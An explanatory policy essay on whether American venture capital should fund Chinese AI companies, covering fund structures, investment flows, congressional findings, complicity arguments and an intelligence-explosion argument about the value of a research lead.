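# Should American venture capital fund Chinese AI companies?

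## How American venture money reaches Chinese AI companies

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for part ownership. The investors usually provide some advice and contacts as well. American venture firms have funded Chinese start-ups on a large scale since the mid-2000s. Some Chinese companies now train general-purpose AI models that compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and many others use AI to run cars, warehouses or factories. American investors, the institutions that supply their money and the US government disagree about which of these companies, if any, Americans should fund.

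An American can acquire part of a Chinese AI company in several ways, and an objection to one often does not apply to the others.

### How a venture fund works

A venture fund is a partnership in which the fund managers, or general partners, choose the companies. The limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and rich families, supply nearly all the money and have no say over individual investments. Typically, a fund runs for about ten years, and the managers charge around 2 percent a year and keep about a fifth of the profit. Limited partners promise a sum at the start, and the managers call it in as they find companies to invest in, so a limited partner may not know for several years which companies it owns a share of.

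Start-ups raise money in rounds, and the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* sets out the usual order. Angel investors and seed funds pay for a prototype, a Series A round pays for a product and the first customers, and Series B and later rounds pay for expansion, which for an AI company often means computing power. Early-stage AI deals averaged about $11.8 million worldwide in 2025, and later-stage deals averaged $131 million. The company issues new shares in each round, which reduces the percentage that earlier investors own. The lead investor usually negotiates the price and often takes a board seat, which gives it a vote on large decisions and detailed knowledge of the company's plans.

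Investors get their money back at the exit, when the company lists on a stock exchange or another company buys it. For Chinese AI companies, the median wait for an exit had reached nearly ten years by 2025, according to *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, a note from the data firm PitchBook (Tng and George, 2026). A fund that wants to leave earlier has to find a buyer for its stake, so divesting is harder than it sounds.

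### From an endowment to a Chinese operating company

Suppose an American university endowment promises $50 million to a $500 million fund, and the fund pays $20 million for a 10% stake in a Chinese start-up. Because the endowment provides a tenth of the fund's money, its share of the investment is $2 million.

Chinese founders who want to raise dollars usually set up a holding company in the Cayman Islands. An American venture fund will probably buy shares in that company rather than in the Chinese company itself. These are preferred shares, which pay out first if the company sells for a disappointing price. The Cayman company owns a Hong Kong company, which owns a subsidiary in mainland China, where the dollars are converted to renminbi.

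Chinese law limits foreign ownership in many internet businesses, so the company that holds the licences often belongs on paper to the Chinese founders. The mainland subsidiary controls that company through contracts, which include service agreements that pass the profits to the subsidiary and an option to buy the founders' shares. Lawyers call this structure a variable interest entity. The invested money is eventually used to pay engineers in Beijing or rent processors. In return, the endowment holds a tenth of a fund that holds a tenth of a Cayman company, whose claim on the business may rest on those contracts.

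If the start-up succeeds, the money returns to investors by the same route, with a profit. Suppose later rounds shrink the fund's stake to 7 percent and the start-up then lists at a value of $2 billion. The stake is worth $140 million, a gain of $120 million. The managers keep a fifth of the gain, $24 million, and the limited partners divide the remaining $116 million of the proceeds. The endowment gets $11.6 million for its $2 million. This example ignores annual fees and, more importantly, the start-ups in the same fund that failed. It also assumes that Beijing allows the exit, which the case of the start-up Manus has put in doubt.

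### Four routes

The endowment in this example used the simplest route, an American fund that invests in China directly. GGV Capital, a Californian firm, ran such funds for years. *The CCP's Investors* (2024), an investigation of five American firms by the House Select Committee on the CCP, reports that GGV opened its first Chinese office in 2005 and came to have roughly half its partners in China. In 2018 one of its managing partners still described it as "one fund" across both countries. American firms in China also ran renminbi funds alongside their dollar funds, partly because renminbi funds could invest in fields that Beijing restricts for foreigners. The two kinds of fund often shared partners and a brand, and the committee counted both. This probably overstates the American money in some cases, since Sequoia Capital told the committee that its Chinese arm's renminbi funds had no American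 limited partners.

In a second route, an American endowment bypasses American fund managers and becomes a limited partner in a Chinese venture firm, where people in Beijing or Shanghai pick the companies. *American investors shouldn't be 'arming the enemy'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a dispute over this practice. After a news report that Chinese firms with American backers were funding would-be rivals to OpenAI, Keith Rabois, then a partner at the American firm Founders Fund, wrote that it should be illegal. When someone replied that the firms were Chinese, Rabois answered that they should then not be allowed to take money from American limited partners. This route gives the American investor the least control of any. It is also the hardest to measure, because deal databases generally record which fund joined a round but contain little information about whose money was in the fund.

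Corporations invest too, and they tend to want something besides a return. Qualcomm Ventures, the investment arm of the American chip designer, backed ZongMu, a Chinese developer of automated driving systems. The Wire China's *Who Is Qualcomm Ventures* (2023) reports that Qualcomm also gave ZongMu access to its Snapdragon processors. That access may have mattered more than the money, because Chinese investors could have supplied cash more easily than the chips.

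Even a purely financial investor brings a company credibility as well as money. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, gives the example of Intel Capital, whose stake in the AI chip company Easy Tech raised that company's profile and attracted more money from a state-backed venture firm in Zhuhai. Other investors take a well-known American shareholder as a sign that somebody competent has reviewed the company's finances. This effect is hard to put a dollar value on, and no total of dollars invested includes it.

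The last route is buying listed shares, which anyone with a brokerage account can do. Luong counted 252 Chinese companies on the three largest US exchanges in 2023. Buying listed shares is not venture capital, and in most purchases the money goes to the previous shareholder, because the company receives cash only when it issues new shares. But a healthy stock market lets venture investors cash out, so it affects how much they are willing to invest at the start.

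US law now bans some of these investments and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) lists exceptions for publicly traded shares and for some limited-partner stakes, so the law mainly restricts direct deals.

### How much money

The most cited figures come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which searched Crunchbase for deals made between 2015 and 2021. It found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals, or 17 percent of the 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies. The rounds that included an American investor raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, or 37 percent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised.

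People often misread the $40.2 billion figure. It is the full size of every round with at least one American investor, including any money from Chinese, Japanese or Saudi investors, and CSET could not determine how much came from Americans. If Americans supplied a quarter of the money in those rounds (a number chosen only for illustration), their share of all funding was about 9 percent. DP Tribune's *US Firms Pumping Billions Into China's AI Sector* misreported the 37 percent, a share of funding, as a share of transactions.

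Dividing the totals gives an average of about $100 million for rounds with an American investor and about $37 million for rounds without one. These averages don't show whether Americans picked more promising companies or their presence attracted other investors. A few firms did much of the investing. According to the Taipei Times (2023), GGV took part in 43 of the investments, followed by Qualcomm Ventures with 13 and Intel Capital with 11.

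The boom was over by the time these figures came out. In *Last Year, US Venture Investment in China Plummeted to One-Quarter*, Park cites estimates from the consultancy Rhodium Group that US venture investment in China across all sectors fell from a peak of $17.4 billion in 2018 to less than $4 billion in 2019, as the trade war spread to technology.

Sequoia Capital, the best-known American investor in China, left in 2023, at least formally. It had set up Sequoia Capital China with local partners in 2005. The two businesses raised money from some of the same American institutions and shared profits and some back-office work. Neil Shen, who ran the Chinese business, was also a "steward" of the whole firm. In summer 2023 Sequoia announced that it would split off the Chinese business, which now operates as HongShan. GGV announced a similar split the same year, shortly after the congressional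 investigation began.

The House Select Committee on the CCP thought the splits would probably reduce the flow of American expertise to Chinese companies, but it was much less sure they would reduce the flow of money. As of 2023, American investors were still the largest single source of capital for Sequoia's Chinese arm, and the separation did not bar them from backing HongShan afterwards. The split turned an American firm's Chinese business into a Chinese firm with American limited partners, so an endowment that had invested in the old Chinese funds could keep investing much as before.

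Direct American activity kept falling. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) counts rounds in all sectors that included an American venture investor:

| Period | Rounds | Total value of the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 216 | $8.26 billion |
| 2023 | 116 | $3.93 billion |
| First quarter of 2024 | 21 | $0.28 billion |

Technology funding fell more steeply than the totals in the table. One clothing retailer's $2 billion round made up half of the 2023 total. Funding for technology, media and telecommunications companies fell about 80 percent, from about $3.3 billion in 2022, or about 40 percent of that year's total, to $653 million in 2023. By the first quarter of 2025, Americans supplied under 2 percent of venture funding for Chinese technology companies, according to China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens*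 (2025). That funding totaled $6.9 billion for the quarter, so the American share was less than $140 million.

PitchBook has the latest figures for AI alone, and they cover foreign investors of every nationality. Tng and George report that deals with at least one foreign investor made up 9 to 10 percent of Chinese AI deal value at the peak between 2018 and 2021, 3.7 percent in 2023 and 7.1 percent in 2025. The 2025 share comes to about $750 million, again including the Chinese money in the same rounds. In 2026, up to April 12, the share jumped to 21.6 percent. This is weak evidence of a revival, because only about eight of the 286 deals (2.9 percent) had a foreign investor, and a single $2 billion round would be enough to produce the jump.

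PitchBook's peak of 10 percent for all foreign investors is hard to reconcile with CSET's 37 percent for Americans alone. The gap probably arises partly because one database can classify firms like Sequoia Capital China as American while another classifies them as Chinese. Neither number should be taken as the true American share, but the sources do show the same direction of change since 2021.

The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country's AI Prowess Rises* reported in September 2026 that American venture capitalists who had sharply cut their Chinese investments were still making weeks-long trips to meet founders there. In November 2026, Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* described foreign investment moving away from offshore dollar funds and toward partnerships between multinational venture firms and Chinese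 local government funds. An American who joined such a partnership would be investing alongside a branch of the Chinese state.

### Three kinds of company

"Chinese AI company" covers businesses with little in common, and the American money has not gone to them evenly.

Most people in this debate are thinking of companies that develop general models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. In China these include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, StepFun, Zhipu and MiniMax, the last two of which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. No American venture firm is prominent among the publicly known backers of these five, though American limited partners may hold small stakes through Chinese funds. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in October 2026 from Chinese technology investors and state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Fortune (2026) reported that in late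 April the Chinese authorities told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without clearance.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the large exception on American backing. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Sequoia invested more than $1 billion in it. ByteDance became known for its news and video apps, and it now also trains some of China's strongest general models. Investors who bought into an app company therefore ended up owning part of an AI lab without making a new decision, which complicates any plan to fund Chinese app companies but not AI labs.

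Application companies use AI models, their own or someone else's, to build products for a particular use. WeRide, which makes driverless vehicles, listed on Nasdaq in October 2024, and the American chip company Nvidia disclosed a small stake the following winter. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, makes a software agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The Californian firm Benchmark invested in it in 2025, before Meta agreed to buy it. American venture firms have found application companies the most natural fit because they need less capital than model developers and can sell abroad.

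American investors have also backed Chinese makers of robots and factory systems. DP Tribune, drawing on the CSET study, lists two of these deals among the largest American investments from 2015 to 2021. Goldman Sachs was the sole investor in a round for the robotics company 1KMXC, and three American venture firms backed Geek+, whose robots move goods around warehouses. HongShan is an early shareholder in Unitree, which makes walking robots, so any American money in that stake came through limited partners. None of these companies sells anything that an American AI lab sells today. The argument about them is separate from the one about DeepSeek, and is about whether their success helps the labs by creating demand for models or helps China's industry and army at America's expense.

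### Who is deciding

Three different people could face the question of whether American venture capital should fund these companies, and the right answer may differ for each.

A fund manager decides on one company at a time, investing mostly limited partners' money, and owes them a return. If the manager turns down a good Chinese start-up on moral grounds, the limited partners lose most of the potential return, and another investor may take the fund's place in the round. The manager can also appeal to the law. Sequoia told the House Select Committee on the CCP that it had entered China when US government policy encouraged businesses to invest there. That was true, but it doesn't settle what a fund should do when policy doesn't address an investment or lags behind events.

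A limited partner, such as a university endowment, has to decide earlier and less precisely than a fund manager. It commits its money years before the fund buys into a robotics company or a model developer, so its options are to decline a fund with a Chinese strategy or to write limits into the contract at the start. A university may also have concerns that a fund manager doesn't, such as what its students and donors will tolerate.

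When lawmakers bar an investment, they bar it for every American investor. A fund manager who turns down the deal then need not worry that another American will take it, though a Chinese or Gulf investor still might. A badly drafted law would block investment in harmless companies as well as dangerous ones, and Beijing may respond. Someone can think that a fund should stay away from a certain company without thinking that Congress should forbid the investment. Others may think, as Rabois did, that the matter is too serious to leave to the funds.

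## The case against funding a strategic rival

The main argument against funding Chinese AI companies concerns national security. China is the chief military rival of the United States, and proponents of this argument think Americans who fund Chinese AI are helping to arm it. Rabois described such investments as "arming the enemy" and, Mollman reports, urged the White House to "move on it already".

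Delian Asparouhov, another partner at Founders Fund, took the same position in 2025 after Benchmark invested in Manus. "You're just investing into your enemy," he said in Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark's Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025), and asked, "Why would we be funding the Russia space program in 1972?" Josh Wolfe, co-founder of the New York firm Lux Capital, posted that the deal "makes zero sense", according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025).

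Officials now talk in much the same way. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, called China "our foremost enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wants to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies". President Biden was more guarded when he ordered the first restrictions with *Executive Order 14105* (2023). He called open investment "a cornerstone of our economic policy" and found only that "certain" American investments risked making the threat worse.

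Much of the argument's appeal comes from a comparison with export controls. The US government stops American companies from selling advanced chips to China, and an investor who pays a Chinese company to design its own seems to undermine that restriction. Craig Singleton, a China specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said in ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) that capital "can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can".

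Some of the investors who argue this way would gain from a harder line on China. MacColl's *Josh Wolfe's War* recounts how Wolfe fought his own partners to invest in Anduril, an American weapons company. MacColl's *The Overlapping Galaxies of Delian Asparouhov* covers Asparouhov's commercial space start-up. Companies like these tend to do better when the US government is worried about China. The investors' financial interest is a reason to check their argument, but it doesn't refute it.

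### The argument step by step

Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. The company's work can serve the Chinese military or surveillance state.
2. The Chinese state can compel the company to help.
3. American capital speeds up the work.
4. The investor's gain does not make up for the harm to the public.

If all four are true of a company, Americans should not fund it. But they are not equally true of every Chinese AI company.

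**Military or police use.** Companies that train general models meet this condition almost automatically, since a model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also find them in a power grid's. Makers of drones and facial recognition systems meet it too. Whether an application company does depends on its product. Software that schedules orders in a shirt factory is of very little use to an army, although an arms factory could also use it.

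The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that a start-up with no military customers may acquire some as it grows, and that nobody can tell in advance which start-ups will. Its best example is the chipmaker SMIC. Walden International, a Californian venture firm, first invested in SMIC in 2001, about a year after SMIC was founded. Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on the SMIC board until 2018. SMIC is now China's largest contract chipmaker, and the US government lists it as a Chinese military company. The committee therefore wants to ban investment in whole sectors.

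This is a fair point about chips, but it is hard to know where to stop applying it. Any successful manufacturer might supply an army one day, and an argument this general is against trading with China at all.

Opponents of funding argue that the Chinese state can compel any company based in China to help its military. Pottinger (2024), a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that Chinese law requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence efforts". A duty to help with intelligence does not by itself oblige a company to build weapons, but the Chinese authorities also have plenty of informal power. A company that needs their approval to take American money, as Moonshot does, would probably struggle to refuse the army.

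The premise is weaker for companies that have moved their staff and headquarters abroad. It hardly matters for open-weight models, because the army can download them without asking. The army would need the company's cooperation only for custom work or unpublished models.

American capital makes the most difference to young companies that are short of money and contacts, and very little to listed companies whose existing shares change hands. The security argument depends on whether other investors would replace the Americans. Its proponents stress that money is only part of what an American fund brings. Biden's order also lists prestige, help with management, networks of investors and engineers, and access to markets. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites, for example, a financial training program that GGV ran with Tsinghua University for companies in its network. GGV also introduced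 Chinese internet companies to contacts in the United States.

The flow of money is fairly small today. The US Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications for AI and chips together in the first 21 months of the outbound investment rule, or about five a month. That count excludes exempt deals and any that investors failed to report.

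In every such deal, the investor keeps the profit from a Chinese AI company but bears only a tiny part of any military harm, so a fund's desire to invest is no evidence that the investment is good for the country. Whether the harm is larger than the gain is much harder to say. Suppose a fund makes $120 million on a Chinese start-up and a war with China would cost Americans $10 trillion (a figure chosen only for illustration). The investment then does more harm than good if it raises the chance of war by more than 12 in a million. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so in practice people seem to decide according to how dangerous they think the company is, which brings them back to the question of military use.

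Some opponents add that faster AI progress would itself be dangerous, whatever the Chinese army did with it.

Another security worry is that investing in China gives Beijing some leverage over American investors. Several of the venture firms in the committee's investigation were afraid to cooperate, and one said that its Chinese staff were "scared to death" of handing over basic fund information. Investors can also lobby Washington to protect their Chinese holdings. The committee cites a report that Doug Leone, a Sequoia partner, pressed US officials in 2020 to find a way for TikTok to keep operating in America, when Sequoia owned a large stake in its parent company. A stake in a noodle chain could create the same kind of leverage, so this argument applies to any investment in China.

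### What the Select Committee found

The most detailed evidence for the security case is the investigation of American venture firms that the Select Committee on the CCP published in February 2024. According to its report (Select Committee on the CCP, 2024), the committee began in July 2023 with GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures and Walden International, because public data showed they were among the leading American investors in Chinese AI. It added Sequoia in October. The firms identified their investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and gave details of some of them. The committee also interviewed senior executives and quoted internal investment memos. It relied largely on public material, such as Chinese news reports, company websites and records of bids for contracts, to establish the Chinese companies' military and police connections.

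It concluded that the five firms had invested at least $3 billion in problematic companies, including more than $1.9 billion in AI. The AI figure breaks down as follows:

| Companies, as the committee grouped them | Amount | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $1,412 million | |
| On US blacklists over human rights abuses | $138 million | Megvii, SenseTime, Intellifusion |
| Tied to state surveillance or Uyghur forced labor | $24 million | Moqi, Bochuang |
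| On US blacklists over support for the military | $197 million | 4Paradigm, DJI, Qihoo 360 |
| Supporting the military or its contractors | $154 million | EverSec, HAI Robotics, Black Lake |

ByteDance accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total. The committee's complaints about it mostly concern propaganda, censorship and surveillance, but also include some research ties to universities that work with the army. The two military groups account for about $351 million, or 18 percent. Even that includes $69 million for the genomics company BGI and the space companies LandSpace and i-Space, all of which the committee counted under AI.

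The evidence of military use is strong for a few companies. 4Paradigm contracted to supply an academy of the Chinese army's armored forces with software for command decisions. EverSec, a cybersecurity company, contracted to build the army an AI system that detects threats to its networks, and won further military bids in 2019 and 2020. An investor could have found out about at least some of these direct sales to the military.

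The connection is weaker for other companies. Hangzhou YuShu, the robot maker better known as Unitree, won a bid in 2020 to supply robot technology to a state company that makes ballistic missiles. Black Lake sells factory software to the arms manufacturer NORINCO, among other customers. HAI Robotics, which makes warehouse robots, had only sought a contract with a state defense company. Aplux, which received $4 million from Qualcomm Ventures, is on the list because it set up a joint laboratory with a university that does defense research. Some American technology companies would probably fail a test this broad if China applied it to them.

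The Select Committee on the CCP did not show that American money paid for any particular weapon, or that these companies would have grown more slowly without it. In its *Summary of Select Committee Investigation Findings on American Venture Capital* (2024), the committee asked whether China could have built world-class AI and chip industries without American investment, but did not answer. The summary is also less careful than the full report. It describes 4Paradigm's work for the Chinese army as AI for "autonomous weapons systems", whereas the full report describes software to help commanders make decisions.

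It is also unclear how much of the military-linked money was American. Judging by the committee's figures for each company, Sequoia's Chinese arm supplied about $214 million of the $351 million total, in renminbi. If Sequoia was right that its renminbi funds had no American limited partners, American pension funds and endowments could have supplied at most about two-fifths of the total. For 4Paradigm, only about $5 million of $81 million came from a dollar fund with American backers. The committee counted the renminbi anyway, which is reasonable if the worry is about know-how, but less so if it is about American retirees' savings.

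The committee looked at only five firms and only at companies with publicly known links, so the true total for American venture capital is probably higher.

The report also lists Moonshot AI, which received $30 million from Sequoia's Chinese arm starting in March 2023. The committee put it in a separate group for generative AI and named no military customer. The security case against funding generative AI companies, the kind that worries people most today, therefore rests on what a general model could do for an army, and the investigation adds little to that case.

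### The comparison with the Soviet space program

Asparouhov's question about 1972 is rhetorical, since hardly any American at the time would have wanted to pay for Soviet rockets. But a venture fund that backs a Chinese company gets a share of it, whereas the Soviet space program was part of the state and had no shares to sell, so an American could only have given or lent it money.

The American and Chinese economies are also far more entangled than the American and Soviet economies ever were. American trade in goods with the Soviet Union was less than $1 billion in 1972, while trade with China was more than $500 billion in 2024. Most customers of Chinese AI companies are ordinary businesses and consumers, whereas the Soviet rocket program grew out of ballistic missiles and stayed close to the military, even though it also launched weather and communications satellites.

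1972 is an odd year to pick, because that May President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement to cooperate in space. In 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The Americans shared engineering with the Soviets but did not fund them.

People who favor the comparison reply that Chinese companies are private only in name because of military-civil fusion, a policy that Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the 2010s. The Chinese leadership is trying to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces so that each can use the other's technology. The government sets up joint research centers, supports companies that do defense work and encourages private firms to supply the military. In 2017, for example, Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company that Sequoia's Chinese arm had backed, began leading a national center for military and civilian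 cyber defense. That year Alibaba's cloud business also signed a fusion agreement with NORINCO.

The policy's reach is disputed. Pottinger told Congress that it "systematically mandates" that all technological advances be available to the military and the intelligence services. The House Select Committee on the CCP similarly concluded that no Chinese technology company is truly private. Yet the committee's own examples look more like ordinary procurement with government encouragement, in which companies bid for contracts and advertise the ones they win. The chief executive of AirLook, a drone company that GGV backed, said the company had benefited from policies that "encourage" fusion. Some barriers to fusion presumably remain, since the leadership needs a strategy to break them down.

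None of this would be much comfort in a war, when the Chinese government could take what it needed. American companies also work with their military, and Wolfe is proud to fund one that does, but they can refuse a contract or sue the government far more easily than Chinese companies can. Military-civil fusion therefore answers much of the objection that these are private firms, but not the objections about trade ties or civilian uses.

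The Kama River truck plant might be a closer Cold War parallel. In the 1970s American companies supplied equipment for this huge Soviet plant, partly on credit from the US Export-Import Bank. It made ordinary trucks for a civilian economy, and the Soviet army later used some of them in Afghanistan. The deal was legal and profitable, and detente was popular at the time. Opponents of funding Chinese industrial robots could cite it more fairly than the space program. Even so, trucks did not decide the Cold War, and the example doesn't show how much the American equipment helped the Soviet army.

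The comparison also fits only some companies. It is almost literally true of LandSpace, which builds rockets and contracted with China's Central Military Commission in 2020, but it is just rhetoric when applied to a company that uses AI to spot faulty bottle caps.

### Complicity

The argument so far depends on consequences, so it fails if a Chinese or Gulf investor would have supplied the same money at the same time. Many people would still object to investing in some of these companies because they think it is wrong to take part in serious wrongdoing, or to profit from it, even when staying out prevents none of it.

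In a 1973 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do the research with more enthusiasm. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning missed something important, because it treats George's own part in the work as just one more way for the work to get done.

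An investor is further from the harm than George would be, and how much it is to blame depends on what it knew, how directly its money helped and how bad the wrong was. On all three counts, the surveillance cases in the committee's report look worse than most of the military ones. When GGV invested in Megvii in 2019, about two-thirds of the company's revenue came from Chinese surveillance projects, and GGV had noted with approval in an internal memo that the Ministry of Public Security used Megvii's technology. Walden's memo on Intellifusion, another facial recognition company, listed the company's expansion into Xinjiang as a "pro". GGV told the committee that it had not known of any abuse of Megvii's technology and that the company's prospectus described civil uses, but the memo showed no sign that GGV had looked into possible abuse, which makes that defense harder to accept.

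Limited partners usually know much less about a venture fund's holdings than its managers do. In its summary, the Select Committee on the CCP imagined American soldiers under fire from a Chinese drone that their retirement savings had helped to build. This objection is more about complicity than consequences, because the drone would be just as deadly if Saudi savers had paid for it. But a pension fund that did not know what it owned has done little wrong until it learns the facts or decides not to ask. It can ask for a list of holdings, and any limits in its contract with the venture fund can cover companies that sell to the army or the police.

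Selling a stake later is less satisfactory than not investing in the first place. GGV tried to sell its Megvii shares and had trouble finding buyers. A sale would end GGV's involvement in the company, but Megvii would keep the money GGV had invested.

Concern about complicity does not justify refusing every Chinese AI company. A fund has good reason to avoid a firm that helps the police track Uyghurs, and a weaker reason to avoid a firm that the state might commandeer. Frontier labs fall in between, because an investor can foresee military use of a general-purpose model even without knowing of any.

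This reason also suits a fund or an endowment better than Congress, which usually has to show that a ban prevents some harm. But such a ban has a precedent. US law bans imports of cotton from Xinjiang because of forced labor there, even though other countries can still buy it.

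## The argument from an intelligence explosion

The military argument applies to Chinese AI labs in much the same way as to Chinese drone makers, but some opponents of American funding think the labs are a special case. They expect AI systems to take over most of the work of improving AI, after which progress could become so fast that a small gap between two labs grows into a large one within months. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. If one is coming soon, $20 million for the right lab at the right time could do more harm than $200 million for a drone maker.

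### The feedback loop

An AI lab can improve its models by using more compute or by developing better software, which here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. Until recently, people did nearly all the research on software. If AI systems could do all of it, they would find improvements that produce better systems, and those systems would do the next round of research faster on the same chips.

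*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, analyzes this loop in detail. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a lab that has just trained a frontier model could probably use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. Human researchers were already doubling the efficiency of AI software about every six months. With so many automated researchers, it might double every month or two.

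That alone does not make progress keep accelerating, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each new one takes more work. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and a certain number of papers doubles the efficiency of the software, which lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Here are two versions, one in which each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last and one in which it takes half as many again:

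| Doubling | Researchers | Papers, if the number triples | Time | Papers, if the number rises by half | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Progress slows down in the first version and speeds up in the second. The workforce doubles each time the software does, so progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. In the second version, the doubling times add up to eight months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite. Real progress would reach physical limits before then, but nobody knows how far off those limits are.

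Forethought expresses the condition as a single number, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. The time per doubling is therefore multiplied by 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, which is less than one whenever r is greater than one.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings are still a roughly thirty-fold improvement in under a year, so even a loop that is slowing down could be alarming for a while. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

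The evidence on r comes from past human research. For image recognition, Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimization. After accounting for improvements that these figures leave out, Forethought guesses that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more compute every year and the model assumes a fixed amount. Forethought thinks an explosion is "at least decently likely" under these assumptions, but the range includes values below one.

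### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two labs follow the same path and one is six months behind the other. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of two. If capability doubles every three months, the leader gets two doublings ahead in the same six months, which is a factor of four. In general the factor is 2 raised to the length of the lead divided by the doubling time:

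| Doubling time | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 512 |

"Capability" here means roughly how much thinking a lab's AI can do with its chips. A factor of four is like having four times as many automated researchers, not scoring four times as high on an exam. It is also unclear how much a factor of 64 would be worth in a war or a market, where things besides thinking are scarce too.

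In the table, both labs speed up, with the follower always six months late. The gap grows faster if only the leader speeds up. For example, the leader might start six months ahead, with both labs at a doubling time of 12 months. If the leader's doubling time then falls to three months, it will be ahead by a factor of four after six months. The follower, still at its old pace, will need two more years to reach the level the leader has at that point.

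### From a lead to an investment

A Chinese lab that had $16 billion, about what DeepSeek raised in October 2026, and spent it evenly over two years would spend about $22 million a day. A $20 million investment from an American fund would pay for a little less than a day of the lab's work. It would probably bring the lab's next breakthrough forward by less than that, because extra money tends to achieve less the more a lab already has.

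Even in an intelligence explosion where capability doubles every month, one day of progress adds only about 2 percent. But the argument against funding Chinese AI companies depends more on which lab automates its research first. If that lab pulls away from the others, a day could matter a great deal, though the race is unlikely to be that close.

Suppose the gap at that point is equally likely to be anything from a Chinese lead of three months to an American lead of 12 months. Then a day's advance has about a 1 in 500 chance of changing which country is first. If there is a 10 percent chance of an explosion in this period, and losing first place would cost Americans $10 trillion, the expected cost of the $20 million investment is $2 billion, a hundred times the investment.

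This is how modest funding could matter greatly. I made up the inputs, as anyone would have to. The calculation also assumes that no other investor would have supplied the $20 million, and that the lab can turn money into research, when what it really lacks may be chips. If others would have supplied 95 percent of the money, and the chip shortage makes the rest only a tenth as useful, the expected cost falls from $2 billion to $10 million. However fast AI improves, the argument therefore depends on how much of the money others would have supplied and how much research the lab could do with the rest.

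Early funding moves a company ahead by far more than a day. Sequoia's Chinese arm first backed Moonshot more than three years before Moonshot released the model that alarmed Washington. By the time an intelligence explosion looks close, it would mostly be too late for investors to reconsider early rounds, and their money would make little difference in late ones.

### How much AI research AI does now

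The argument would be academic if AI were no good at AI research. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how much its own researchers use AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the main results were these:

| Tasks that would take a person | Completed unaided, March | Completed unaided, October |
|---|---|---|
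| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices. OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 percent.

Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". In the interviews they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a small sign of progress towards AI that can improve itself, because choosing what to try is the part of research that people have been slowest to hand over.

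An agent that finishes half of its tasks might do little to speed up progress if people have to check all of its work. The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

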